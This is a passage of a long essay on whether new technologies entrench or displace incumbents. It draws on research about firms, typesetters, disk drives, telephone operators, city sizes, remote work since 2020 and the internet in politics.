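The second condition is the direction in which the system sends information. Departmental records helped city managers in the Irvine studies monitor the people below them, while ERP seems to have helped plant managers decide without asking the people above. But both systems hold similar kinds of data, such as orders and spending, and the data doesn't determine who may see it. Bloom and colleagues report a survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms, in which most agreed that ERP gave top managers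 more and better information, and most said the same about middle managers. A plant manager who can see the stock figures can act on them at once, but a head office that sees the same figures can question the decision afterwards. An AI assistant that answers a junior employee's questions and also reports on the employee's work would similarly help the employee act independently and make the employee easier to monitor.

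Information can also go to people outside the hierarchy. In a 1988 study that Kraemer and Dedrick discuss, Judith Innes looked at federal rules that required agencies to gather data for environmental assessments and community development grants. Officials seldom used the data directly in their decisions, but citizens used them to raise issues and take part in planning. Because the law set what the agencies had to collect, managers could not simply leave out inconvenient data.

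Whoever sets up a system usually decides where its information goes, so the two conditions often lead to the same result. They can conflict when delegating decisions would save money but weaken senior people's control. In Bloom and colleagues' model, a firm delegates whenever that is cheaper, while under the reinforcement hypothesis the people in control keep what they have. Kraemer and Dedrick note in their review that private firms answer for their profits and public agencies for their political goals. A firm with strong competitors may therefore have to accept a reorganisation that a city hall could refuse.

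## When established firms and occupations do lose their place, 1986 to today

Planters and city managers mostly kept their positions when new machines arrived, but many manufacturers have lost theirs to newcomers. Since the 1980s, management scholars have studied why a new technology displaces some established firms while others survive one that looks just as threatening.

### Skills that a breakthrough makes worthless

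In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified technological breakthroughs by their effect on the skills of existing firms, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. A competence-enhancing breakthrough makes a product much better or cheaper using knowledge the industry already has. A competence-destroying breakthrough requires new knowledge and makes the old knowledge worthless. Tushman and Anderson expected established firms to introduce competence-enhancing breakthroughs and newcomers to introduce competence-destroying ones.

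They tested this on cement, airlines and minicomputers, following each American industry from its beginnings to 1980. In the 1880s, cement makers burned their raw materials in upright kilns, one batch at a time. The rotary kiln, which spread in the 1890s, was a long, slowly turning tube that produced cement continuously, and experience with upright kilns was little help in running it. Thomas Edison's much longer kiln of the next decade worked on the same principle, so firms with rotary kilns could adopt it easily. In airlines, Tushman and Anderson found no competence-destroying change. Even with jets, airlines could use what they already knew about running routes and maintaining fleets.

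The results supported their expectations. New firms introduced the competence-destroying breakthroughs, after which the industry became more turbulent as firms entered and left, while established firms introduced the competence-enhancing ones, after which it became more stable. Firms that pioneered either kind of breakthrough grew faster than others. But the study covered only a handful of breakthroughs in three industries, and scholars who already know which firms failed may be quicker to judge that those firms' skills had become obsolete.

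An incumbent can also acquire skills it lacks. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in the search for cancer drugs, argues that researchers need to ask how easily a firm can get the new knowledge as well as how much of its old knowledge has lost value. When the same expertise loses value at two firms, the one that can hire or collaborate with the right scientists may still keep up.

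### Who profits from an invention

The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner, the machine whose arrival Barley observed in two Massachusetts hospitals. Within about eight years EMI had left the business, and competitors including General Electric had taken the market. EMI was good at the technology, but hospitals also needed training, repairs and support. General Electric already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals and had staff to provide these services.

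David Teece's *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* uses cases like this one to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. One factor is how easily others can copy the invention. Patents protect some chemical products well, but competitors can often design around a patent, and secrecy works only if the product does not reveal how it was made. Another factor is the stage of the industry. While firms are still trying out different designs, a good design can win customers by itself. Once the industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete more on price, and large factories and sales networks matter more.

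These factories and networks are complementary assets, the things a firm needs to profit from a technology besides the technology itself. Some are generic, such as a factory that could make many products, and an inventor can rent them on reasonable terms. Others are specialised to the product and hard to build quickly, so their owners can demand a large share of the profit.

When an invention needs a service network to sell, most of the profit can go to whoever holds the scarcer of the two. Suppose that a new scanner would earn $100 million if a firm with a national service network sold it, and nothing otherwise. If one company holds a strong patent on the scanner and three others own networks, the three compete to sell it, and the patent holder can keep most of the money. If the patent is weak, so that five companies can build the scanner, but only one company owns a network, the five compete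 for access to the network, and its owner can keep most of the money.

Established firms are more likely to own such assets. In industries where copying is easy, an entrant can therefore make a breakthrough without much changing the ranking of firms. Biotechnology companies were in a better position because patents protected many of their discoveries, but they still needed someone to run large clinical trials and sell to doctors. Many formed alliances with older drug companies, which gained access to the new science in return.

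### The typesetters' font libraries

Typesetting machines are a good test of Teece's argument because several changes in the industry made the incumbents' technical skills obsolete. In the Linotype machine of 1886, an operator typed a line of text and the machine cast it in molten metal. The next machines projected images of letters onto photographic film, later ones formed the letters on a cathode-ray tube, and the last drew them with a laser. A company that was good at casting metal had to learn optics and electronics, then digital computing.

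Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the typesetter industry from 1886 to 1990. The established companies invested in new technology, contrary to the common explanation that such firms fail because they neglect it. They struggled because their new machines were often worse than the newcomers'. Some still survived, including Mergenthaler Linotype, which had made the original machine.

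Tripsas traces the incumbents' fortunes to their investment, their technical ability, and the specialised complementary assets they still held. The most distinctive asset was the font library. Newspapers and publishers wanted to keep the look of their pages, each manufacturer controlled its own typefaces, and a large collection took many years to build. Customers could therefore have good reason to buy a slower machine from their old supplier. These assets gave incumbents time to catch up on the technology. Incumbents were most at risk when a change made both their skills and these assets obsolete at once.

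This case covers only one industry, and font libraries are an unusually durable asset. But it shows that a competence-destroying breakthrough does not always unseat an incumbent. Tushman and Anderson's distinction is therefore a more reliable guide to who will build the better machine than to who will sell the most.

### Why capable firms fail

Some incumbents fail even though they have money, customers and good engineers. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered one explanation, which distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together, which they called architectural knowledge. A maker of large ceiling fans knows about motors and blades, but in a small portable fan the same parts affect each other differently. As a firm grows, it organises its departments and habits around one architecture, and its engineers stop noticing that they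 rely on it.

Their evidence came from the machines that print circuit patterns on to silicon wafers. The industry went through five generations of these machines between 1962 and 1986, and a different company led each one:

| Generation | Leader and its share of sales | Share won by the previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Under 1% |
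| Scanning projection aligners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 21% |
| First steppers | GCA, 55% | 10% |
| Second-generation steppers | Nikon, 70% | 12% |

Kasper Instruments, a strong maker of contact aligners, is their most detailed example. A contact aligner presses the patterned mask against the wafer, while a proximity aligner holds it a tiny distance away to avoid damage. The whole machine had to be more precise to hold this gap steady, but Kasper's engineers treated the mechanism that set the gap as an addition to their existing machine. When customers complained, Kasper blamed the customers' own processes. When its engineers examined Canon's successful aligner, they dismissed it as a copy of their own.

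The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Other Disruption*, calls this supply-side disruption and considers it a greater threat to a company's survival than a change in what customers want. His example is the iPhone, which only newer entrants such as Samsung could seriously challenge, because they had no established way of making phones to undo. Gans also thinks incumbents can survive repeated changes of architecture, partly by keeping their organisation integrated instead of dividing it to match the product's parts.

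Clayton Christensen gave a different explanation in the 1990s, based mainly on the disk drive industry. In his account, the incumbents understood the new technology but did not pursue it because their best customers did not want it. Around 1980, new companies began to sell eight-inch drives, which held far less data than the 14-inch drives in mainframes. Mainframe makers had no use for the smaller drives, so the established drive makers saw little reason to invest in them, and two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced one. The newcomers sold to minicomputer makers, who valued the small size, and improved their drives until they were good enough for mainframes too.

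How long this takes depends on two growth rates. Suppose that customers want k times the capacity that the small drive offers, that their demands grow at a rate d a year, and that the drive improves at a faster rate g. The drive catches up after

T = ln(k) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + d))

years. By Christensen's estimates, the capacity of mainframe drives grew by about 15 per cent a year and that of eight-inch drives by more than 40 per cent. At these rates, a drive with a quarter of the capacity that customers want needs about seven years to catch up. An incumbent that ignores the drive may go on making good profits for most of that time, so its decision looks sensible until quite late.

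Christensen's theory became very popular, but its evidence has drawn heavy criticism. Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* questions the definition of a disruptive technology, the theory's use for prediction, and its account of incumbents that succeed. If people call a technology disruptive only after it has brought down established firms, no case can count against the theory, and cases chosen because incumbents fell cannot show how often incumbents cope. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tried to measure this by tracking technologies in several markets, whether or not an incumbent had fallen. They counted a technology as disrupted when a newer one overtook its performance, and a firm as disrupted when a firm using the newer technology overtook its market share. Entrants whose technology had started out inferior, as Christensen's theory describes, caused only 8 per cent of the technology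 disruptions and 25 per cent of the firm disruptions.

The mechanism is still plausible for disk drives, but it looks like one route to displacement among several, and an uncommon one.

### The telephone operators

Workers have fewer ways than firms to protect themselves against a change that makes their skill worthless. In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With dial telephones, equipment at the exchange made the connection instead. AT&T, which ran most of the network, converted its exchanges one at a time. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out. About 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1940.

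Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used newspaper reports and AT&T records to date when American cities switched from manual to mechanical telephone exchanges. They focused on 2,845 smaller cities, which usually switched all at once, and 261 had done so by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately and permanently fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

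To learn what happened to the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census, although many had married and taken a new surname. They used family trees that genealogists and descendants had put online. This let them follow more than 27,000 operators for ten years and compare them with operators in cities without dial service, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. They then looked at young women who reached working age after the change:

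| Group | Working as an operator | Working at all | Typical pay of their occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing operators, ten years later | −8 points | −4 points | About 5% lower |
| Existing operators over 25 | −12 to −14 points | −7 points | 3–4% lower |
| Women aged 16 to 25 in later years | −0.7 points | No clear change | 1% lower |

Older operators lost the most. Many women held the job only briefly before marriage, and AT&T memos reported turnover of up to 40 per cent a year. Women over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of it, and after the change some of them left paid work altogether.

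The finding for later cohorts is less certain than it looks. Operators were such a small share of young women that even if every lost job had left a woman without work, employment would have fallen by only 0.7 points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the estimate does not quite rule this out. Changes in other jobs are better evidence that the women found work. Among young women with jobs, the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8, together nearly matching the 1.5-point loss in telephone work. If these occupations had only kept their relative size, the increases would have been about 0.2 and 0.1 points.

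The youngest women went mainly into restaurant work, which paid less than operating, while those in their early twenties more often became secretaries or typists, who earned about as much as operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for the available workers, since dial service saved businesses very little time. But employment fell after the change where the Depression hit hardest, and cities that depended on manufacturing also seem to have adjusted less well.

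The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, then fell to 153,000 in 1940. The occupation survived at first because the network was growing and long-distance calls still needed a person. But the job no longer went mainly to young women. The share of these operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. The technicians who maintained the new equipment were mostly men.

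Dial switching displaced the women who worked at AT&T's switchboards, but the company remained as dominant as before. It served 79 per cent of American telephones by the early 1930s, up from about half in the early 1900s, mainly because it had bought independent companies. It also generally raised its rates when a city changed to dial, using the investment to justify the increase to regulators.

### Competition and the freedom to refuse

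Whether an incumbent can refuse a new technology depends partly on its rivals. In a 2015 article defending technological determinism, Allan Dafoe argued that competition forces groups to adopt technologies that bring wealth or military strength, because those that don't will fall behind until they no longer matter. Over time the surviving groups come to resemble each other in the ways that competition rewards, even if none of them wanted this.

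Dafoe used this to reconcile determinism with social shaping, since each can be right at a different scale. People in one workshop or city hall can shape a machine to suit themselves over a few years, but a whole society competing with others for a century has much less choice. The reinforcement hypothesis could fit American cities so well because no rival city was about to take over a badly run one.

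Evidence from states supports the claim about adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. Over two centuries, countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. Other things also changed between these periods, including the supply of inventions. But most countries rely on technology invented abroad, so their own inventors cannot explain much of the difference.

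Incumbents can bend a technology to their purposes or block it when they are shielded from rivals, but not when they are exposed. A monopoly, a law, distance or a scarce asset can shield them. Kasper was exposed because it could not stop customers from buying Canon's aligners. Font libraries shielded the typesetter companies for a while, though the companies still had to adopt each new technology. A firm can also be shielded while its workers are exposed, as AT&T's operators were. Organising did not protect the operators, since cities where they had unionised by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. This is a weak test of what a strong union could have done, because AT&T had replaced the independent unions with company unions in the early 1920s.

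Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not finish installing it until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that the main obstacle was how much else in the business depended on the operators. AT&T first had to adapt its organisation and the equipment to each other. Even then, dial service was profitable only in large cities, where the number of possible connections had made manual switching very expensive. The delay is weak evidence that monopoly holds back technology, because the independent companies that competed with AT&T after its patents expired in 1894 were free to automate, and only a handful did so in the next 25 years.

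Japan is a clearer case of refusal. Its armies used guns heavily in the late sixteenth century, when warlords were fighting for control of the country. After the Tokugawa shoguns united it, they restricted gun-making to licensed smiths and limited contact with foreigners. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argues that the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a commoner kill a trained swordsman. Perrin exaggerated how far guns disappeared, since farmers kept many for hunting and scaring animals, and two centuries of peace would have reduced demand anyway. But the shoguns had no rival at home or nearby who could punish them for falling behind. That ended in 1853, when American warships arrived in Edo Bay. Within 25 years a new government had drafted commoners into an army with rifles and abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords.

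## Telephones, mobile phones, the internet and the size of cities, 1876 to today

Large cities can be incumbents too. Workers earn more and land costs more there than elsewhere, and firms put up with the rents and traffic to be near each other. Since the telephone was invented in 1876, forecasters have repeatedly expected cheap communication to remove the advantage of being close together, because people who could exchange information just as well from far away would have no reason to pay for it.

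According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, some experts first thought the telephone would mainly solve "the problems of country life". By 1906 one of them called it "the greatest urbanizer on record". Businessmen such as J. P. Morgan used it to run larger businesses without leaving New York, where they could still deal with people in person. Morgan needed to know his clients because he would not lend to a man he did not trust.

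Cuberes (2013), in *Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?*, names the management writer Peter Drucker, Bill Gates and the technology writer George Gilder among those who repeated the forecast between 1989 and 1995, this time about computers. The journalist Frances Cairncross gave the idea its popular name in her book *The Death of Distance*.

### When a call replaces a meeting and when it leads to one

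*Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (Gaspar and Glaeser, 1996) uses a model to test whether the forecast follows from cheaper communication. People in the model either work alone or start a joint project, and they learn how well matched they are with a partner only after a first contact. They then decide whether to continue, how much time to spend, and whether to telephone or meet. An hour together achieves more than an hour on the telephone, but meeting also takes a fixed amount of time to arrange and travel to, so only well-matched pairs find it worthwhile. Cities exist in the model because they reduce that travel.

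Better telephones then have two opposite effects on how often people meet. Some pairs who would have met now call each other. But joint projects become more attractive overall, so more people make contacts, and some of the new contacts lead to meetings.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how either effect can win. Let q be the quality of a match, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that a relationship of intensity i is worth 2q√i, measured in hours of a person's time. An hour on the telephone adds 5 units of intensity and an hour in person adds 30, but a pair who meet must first spend four hours on travel. If each pair chooses the best amount of time, the relationship is worth, after subtracting that time,

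by telephone: 5q²

in person: 30q² − 4

The two are equal at q = 0.4, so the best-matched 60 per cent of pairs meet. Now suppose that better telephones raise the 5 to 14. The two are then equal at q = 0.5, and only half of the pairs meet. What happens to the total depends on how many new contacts people make:

| | Before | After, with 30% more contacts | After, with 5% more contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
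| Contacts | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,050 |
| Pairs who meet | 600 | 650 | 525 |
| Hours spent on meetings, including travel | 11,760 | 13,975 | 11,288 |

With these numbers, the hours spent on meetings rise only if contacts increase by more than about 9 per cent. A better telephone raises the average value of a contact by less than 4 per cent, because the best-matched pairs meet anyway and gain nothing from it. People would therefore have to respond strongly to a small improvement for meeting hours to rise.

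That conclusion depends on each pair using only one way of communicating. In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, Panayides and Kern (2005) let every relationship use both calls and meetings, which is more realistic, since people often call or write to arrange their next meeting. Cities then grow if people meet more when calls become cheaper, which means that the cross-price elasticity between calls and meetings is negative. If a 10 per cent fall in the price of calls led to 2 per cent more meetings, for example, the elasticity would be −0.2. Theory alone does not determine whether the elasticity is negative.

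### Calls, e-mail and distance

Gaspar and Glaeser thought the evidence favoured the view that telephone calls complement meetings, or at least are not strong substitutes for them. If calls mainly replaced meetings, people should call most often where meeting is difficult. But they cite a study which found that in the mid-1970s more than 40 per cent of American telephone calls went to places within two miles, and more than 75 per cent within six. In Japan, Takuo Imagawa found that calls between prefectures were fewer and shorter when the prefectures were further apart, allowing for population and income.

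People who live near each other often share a school, an employer or relatives, so they have more to talk about whether or not they meet. Gaspar and Glaeser acknowledged this problem. Long-distance calls also cost more than local ones. Comparing near and distant places at one time cannot show what happens to meetings when calls become cheaper everywhere.

Cuberes avoided the problem of price by studying internet traffic, which costs users about the same at any distance. On 70 of the world's busiest routes between cities in 2008, traffic was much lower between distant cities than between close ones. But much internet traffic involves no contact between people. For example, someone in Japan who searches Google may reach a server in an American city. Leaving out the quieter routes may also have distorted the result.

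Some studies of individuals suggest that electronic contact replaces time together in person. Cuberes reports Canadian surveys in which heavy internet users spent less time in person with family and friends who lived nearby. People also e-mailed each other more when they were separated by an ocean and more than 3,000 miles, though at shorter distances the amount of e-mail hardly varied.

In the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997), the economist Jed Kolko reported that Americans in the largest cities used e-mail most, even after he controlled for education, but that between 1985 and 1993 the industries that used it most, such as insurance and data processing, shifted jobs from the largest cities to smaller ones, though not to the countryside. Kolko suggested that any new product spreads first in cities because people learn about it from each other, even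 if it later weakens the reason for being there.

The effect on cities may also depend on what people do online. People who use the internet to find nearby restaurants, concerts and clubs benefit more in a large city, which has more of them, while people who use it to reach shops and social contact that their own town lacks benefit more in a small one.

### City sizes and city incomes

A more direct test is where people end up living. Ioannides, Overman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure*, used the populations of 2,955 cities in 24 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, between 1980 and 2000. For each country they ranked the cities by size and fitted the line

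ln(rank) = constant − a × ln(population)

A larger *a* means cities are closer in size. If *a* is 1, the largest city has ten times the population of the tenth largest. The average in their data was 1.37, which makes the largest city about 5.4 times as big as the tenth largest.

Countries with more telephone lines per person had cities of more equal size, and city sizes became more equal as individual countries gained lines. This held after allowing for income, trade, roads and lasting differences between countries. Since telephone lines might follow people as they spread out, Ioannides and colleagues also predicted the number of lines from whether a country had a public telephone monopoly, a private one or competition. The type of telephone market should affect where people live only through the number of lines.

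In their most demanding estimate, an increase of one standard deviation, or about 78 per cent more telephone lines per person, raises a from 1.37 to about 1.43. The largest city would then be 5.0 times as big as the tenth instead of 5.4. Ioannides and colleagues calculate that an increase of this size cuts the number of cities above a million people by about a fifth. This is evidence against entrenchment, though the largest city stays the largest. Cuberes cites the same study as evidence for entrenchment, apparently because it calls a distribution "concentrated" when cities are similar in size.

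The result is less certain than the number of cities studied suggests. Countries with public monopolies had fewer telephone lines than countries with competition, but countries that abolished their monopolies also tended to have fewer lines than their trends predicted, so monopoly does not predict telephone use consistently. The effect of internet use was about a tenth as large as that of telephones, and it disappeared when Ioannides and colleagues used their strictest methods.

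Urbanisation could also make city sizes more equal, even if the telephone had no effect. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) argues that growth may shift from the core of a large city to its suburbs as more of a country's people live in towns. In American data, small settlements near a city of more than a million people grew faster than small settlements far from one. Ioannides and colleagues allowed for farming's share of the economy, but not directly for urbanisation.

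American cities moved further apart in income between 1980 and 2000. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, point out that in 1977 the average worker in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, earned slightly more than the average worker in Manhattan. By the early 2000s the Wayne County worker earned less than 60 per cent as much. Manufacturing had fallen from 55 to 20 per cent of Wayne County's payroll, while finance had risen to almost 40 per cent of Manhattan's.

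In one model, the growing ease of working across long distances helped New York and hurt Detroit. The model has people who invent new products, people who manufacture them, and people in traditional work such as farming. Inventors depend most on close contact and need the least land, so they cluster in a city. When it becomes easier to manage a factory from far away, manufacturers leave for cheaper land, and the city's incomes and property values fall. But cheaper manufacturing also makes each new idea more profitable, so more people become inventors, and they still work in the city. On this explanation, New York and Boston declined in the 1970s and recovered later, while Detroit had too few inventors to replace its factories.

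The real price of a three-minute call from New York to London fell by more than 99 per cent between 1930 and 2000, a large enough drop to affect cities. Glaeser and Ponzetto call the evidence linking it to particular cities only suggestive. Incomes grew faster from 1980 to 2000 in cities with more highly educated occupations, but other changes, such as foreign competition in cars, could also explain this. Almost all of the divergence in incomes between cities happened in the 1980s, before most people had a mobile phone or the internet. If cheaper communication was responsible, it was mainly through the ordinary telephone, along with cheaper freight and air travel.

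City populations can become more equal while incomes become less equal, because a company can keep its managers in an expensive city and move its factory to a small one. The share of American manufacturing workers employed by firms with more than one site had already risen from 51 per cent in 1937 to 73 per cent in 1977.

### Mobile phones and Swiss social networks

The popular version of the argument for cities is about mobile phones. An article in the online magazine Slate said that they make big cities "more attractive and more manageable" because people can arrange a drink at short notice, which is little use if their friends live hundreds of miles away. The article credits Gaspar and Glaeser, but their paper dates from 1996, and its evidence on American calls comes from the fixed telephones of the 1970s.

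*Cities and the Structure of Social Interactions* (Büchel and Ehrlich, 2018) used much better data, a year of anonymous records from the Swiss operator Swisscom that covered about 15 million calls and texts a day and included customers' home areas. The likelihood that two people were in contact fell sharply as the travel time between their homes increased, up to about 100 minutes, after which distance no longer mattered.

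Similar people often live near each other, which could produce this pattern even if travel didn't matter. Büchel and Ehrlich therefore studied a large revision of the public transport timetable, which changed journey times between places. They also followed people who moved house, to separate the effect of living in a city from differences in who chooses to live there.

With that separation, city residents did not have more contacts than people in the countryside, but their contacts were better matched, which Büchel and Ehrlich inferred from how long the relationships lasted. Their networks were also less clustered, meaning that a smaller share of the pairs among a person's contacts were in touch with each other. Contacts who do not know each other are more likely to bring different news, although a tightly knit group may find it easier to enforce good behaviour. Land cost more where networks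 had these features, and Büchel and Ehrlich estimate that the features explain a substantial share of the price premium in cities.

These findings fit part of Gaspar and Glaeser's model, in which better-matched pairs are the ones who meet. The records all date from after mobile phones had spread, so they cannot show whether cities gained from the phones, but they do show that mobile phone users still mostly keep in touch with people nearby. *Calling from the outside*, a related Swiss study by Büchel, Ehrlich and colleagues, found that people with few local contacts were more likely to move.

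### Remote work since 2020

The pandemic tested the old forecast much more severely, because millions of office workers had to work from home. *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on US (Global) Cities* (Ramani, Bloom and Alcedo, 2023) quotes a press prediction that remote work would "eliminate the concept of a metro hub entirely".

City centres did lose people, but most of them did not go far. The researchers call the result a donut, with an emptier middle and a fuller ring. According to SIEPR's *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the centres of the 12 largest American cities lost 8 per cent of their residents after the pandemic began. Address changes recorded by the postal service show where the departing households went:

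| Destination | Share of households that left |
|---|---|
| Suburbs of the same city | 58% |
| Smaller cities | 29% |
| Another of the 12 largest cities | 9% |
| Rural areas | 4% |

House prices in the suburbs have since risen about 40 percentage points more than in the centres. Medium-sized cities such as Cleveland and Nashville, where fewer people can work from home, had a much smaller shift to the suburbs or none, and the smallest cities had none.

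Ramani and Bloom (2021), in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, explained that people stayed close to cities because most remote workers are hybrid, going to the office on some days and working at home on others. Someone who commutes half an hour each way, five days a week, spends five hours travelling. On two days a week, the same five hours allow a journey of 75 minutes each way, which reaches a distant suburb but rarely another region. *Expanding the doughnut*, an OECD paper, finds that the rise in housing demand has spread somewhat beyond the suburbs, past the official boundaries of metropolitan areas.

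Europe looks similar. Kuźmar's *From Core to Periphery?* (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 7,484 European workers, nearly all of them remote or hybrid, of whom 1,206 had moved house since 2020. Two-thirds of the moves were between urban areas, and only 24 people, or 2 per cent of movers, went from an urban area to a rural one. Urban areas had a net loss of 28 people, while intermediate areas, such as towns and suburbs, had a net gain of 18 and rural areas a net gain of ten. The rural gain was about 2 per cent of the sample's rural residents, a larger proportional change than the 0.5 per cent that urban areas lost. The survey recruited people online, and most were young and well educated. The figures may also hide some spreading out, because a move from Paris to a much smaller city would count as a move between urban areas.

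By 2026 the amount of remote work had largely settled. Hill (2026), in *Remote And Hybrid Work Aren't Going Anywhere, New Census Data Suggests*, puts it at about 22 per cent of American employment, despite many employers' orders to return to the office. Davis (2026), in *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026*, reports that office visits rose 6 per cent between January and June, possibly because of those orders.

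Remote work has also divided workers by pay. According to SparkyData's *Who still goes to the office* (2026), about a quarter of working New Yorkers now spend at least part of the week working from home. Before the pandemic the share was the same at every level of pay, but now it rises with pay. Most of the lost commutes were to Manhattan.

Car travel in large U.S. cities rose between 2019 and 2024 even though people commuted less. Chen and González (2026), in *Hybrid Work and the Restructuring of Urban Mobility in U.S. Cities*, studied 15 large metropolitan areas over that period. The share of people working from home rose from about 5 to about 20 per cent, and daily car travel rose by 5.2 kilometres per person. Extra car trips, about one per person every two days, added 8.8 kilometres, and shorter trips offset part of that. This looks like a rebound, in which people use the time they save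 on commuting for errands near home. But the study did not compare remote workers with other people, and some of the increase came from passengers who switched from public transport to cars. The trip figures are also estimates from a simulation based on phone and vehicle data.

### What was scarce in each place

A place kept its rank when new technology made something scarce there more useful, and lost ground when the technology replaced it. Detroit had factories, suppliers and managers in one place, but cheaper communication and freight made that less necessary. New York had many skilled people close together who needed to deal with each other in person, and cheap calls let each of them manage or sell to more of the world. In the 2020s, city centres offered a desk close to colleagues, which hybrid workers need on only some days. Most people who left the centres of the largest American cities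 stayed within commuting distance of the office.

Rural areas gained little because people seldom moved for a better connection. Kuźmar's respondents wanted a better quality of life and affordable housing, and rarely named digital infrastructure as a reason for moving. Kuźmar argues that rural areas would need better services to attract more of them.

This explanation risks being circular, since a researcher can usually find something scarce in a place that has already succeeded. Glaeser and Ponzetto partly avoided this by measuring how many educated workers cities had in 1980 and then comparing the cities' growth over the next twenty years.

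*The work-from-home revolution and the performance of cities* (Bond-Smith and McCann, 2025) presents a model in which workers choose how often to commute. The model predicts that when they need to commute less often, large cities and the areas around them become more desirable, because more people can live far out and still use the city's jobs. Smaller cities suffer as a result, which the paper calls a shadow effect. The American address data can't yet confirm or refute this prediction. They show that 29 per cent of the households leaving the biggest centres went to smaller cities, but they leave out anyone who moved from a smaller city to the suburbs of a large one.

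## The internet, mobile phones and political power, 1990s to today

Some of the writers who expected cheap communication to weaken cities also expected it to weaken political hierarchies. George Gilder thought digital networks would move power from large organisations to individuals. Frances Cairncross thought people would communicate more freely, understand each other better and eventually live in greater peace. Others expected voters to make laws by referendum, with no need for parties or legislatures, or thought people would judge ideas on their merits online, where nobody could see the writer's sex, race or rank.

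In *Real-Time Politics* (2002), Philip Agre, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined ten common claims about the internet and politics. He did not dismiss them outright, but he thought most left out how politics works. Parties and legislatures not only carry messages between voters and governments but also combine many people's opinions into a programme and negotiate over it. Agre warned that if people overlook this work, somebody is likely to manipulate it. Any computer can send data over the internet on the same terms as any other, but politicians with well-known names and long-cultivated contacts still have an advantage.

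### Who took part online

In a 1999 book that Agre discusses, the political scientist Richard Davis predicted that the groups already dominating American politics would dominate it online too, because political news would still come from dealings between officials, interest groups and journalists. Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued much the same about established parties in *Politics as Usual* (2000). Matthew Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) found that although anyone could publish a political website, a small number of sites received most of the links and visits.

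The best-known figures on participation come from a representative survey of Americans in August 2008. The Pew Research Center ran it with the political scientists Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, who had long studied who takes part in politics. Online acts included e-mailing an official, signing a petition and giving money. The survey counted people who had done two or more political acts:

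| Type of act | Income under $20,000 | Income of $100,000 or more | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 18% | 45% | 27 points | 2.5 |
| Online | 8% | 35% | 27 points | 4.4 |

The gap in percentage points is the same online and offline, but the ratio is much higher online. The higher ratio doesn't mean the internet made participation more unequal overall, because many people who acted online may already have been active offline.

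Poorer people were less likely to have internet access, which explains part of the gap in online political participation. But Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2011), in *Who Speaks?*, found little change in the link between class and participation even after allowing for this. People who have just reached voting age usually take part in politics less than their elders, and *Weapon of the Strong?* (2010), by the same researchers, suggests that the web had reduced this difference.

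These findings date from before most people had smartphones, and later work has not settled the matter. According to Karpf (2019), in *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship*, Shelley Boulianne's reviews of the research usually find that internet use slightly increases offline participation, while Bruce Bimber and Lauren Copeland found no consistent relationship in American election surveys from 1996 to 2008. Karpf attributes this disagreement to how quickly the internet changes. A telephone bought in 1950 worked much like one bought in 2000, but the internet of 2019 barely resembled that of the 1990s, so a correct finding can be out of date ten years later.

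### How amplification works

Agre's own explanation starts from institutions, such as parties, courts, professions and families, which give their members roles, goals and accepted ways of pursuing those goals. When a new technology arrives, people mostly use it to pursue the goals they already have, faster or on a larger scale. Agre calls the combined effect of many people doing this a force. His amplification model is the argument that the internet changes little by itself but strengthens existing forces.

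One of his main pieces of evidence is a 1992 history of the American telephone by the sociologist Claude Fischer. Fischer concluded that Americans in the early twentieth century used the telephone "to widen and deepen existing social patterns rather than to alter them". They had more contact with people nearby and far away, mostly within relationships they already had. Fischer did see some change, since the telephone encouraged people to conduct their social lives from home instead of in public.

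A technology can amplify forces that work against each other. Cheaper opinion research helps rival parties compete for the few per cent of voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But a party that controls district boundaries can use the same research to draw safe seats for itself. Agre thought the second effect had outweighed the first in US congressional elections, since few districts were seriously competitive.

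An institution can also withstand growing pressure for a time and then give way. Suppose a government can contain protests of up to 50,000 people, and word of mouth brings out 20,000. A technology that doubles the turnout to 40,000 leaves the government in place, but one that triples it may bring the government down. If the police use the same technology to find the organisers, the turnout may shrink.

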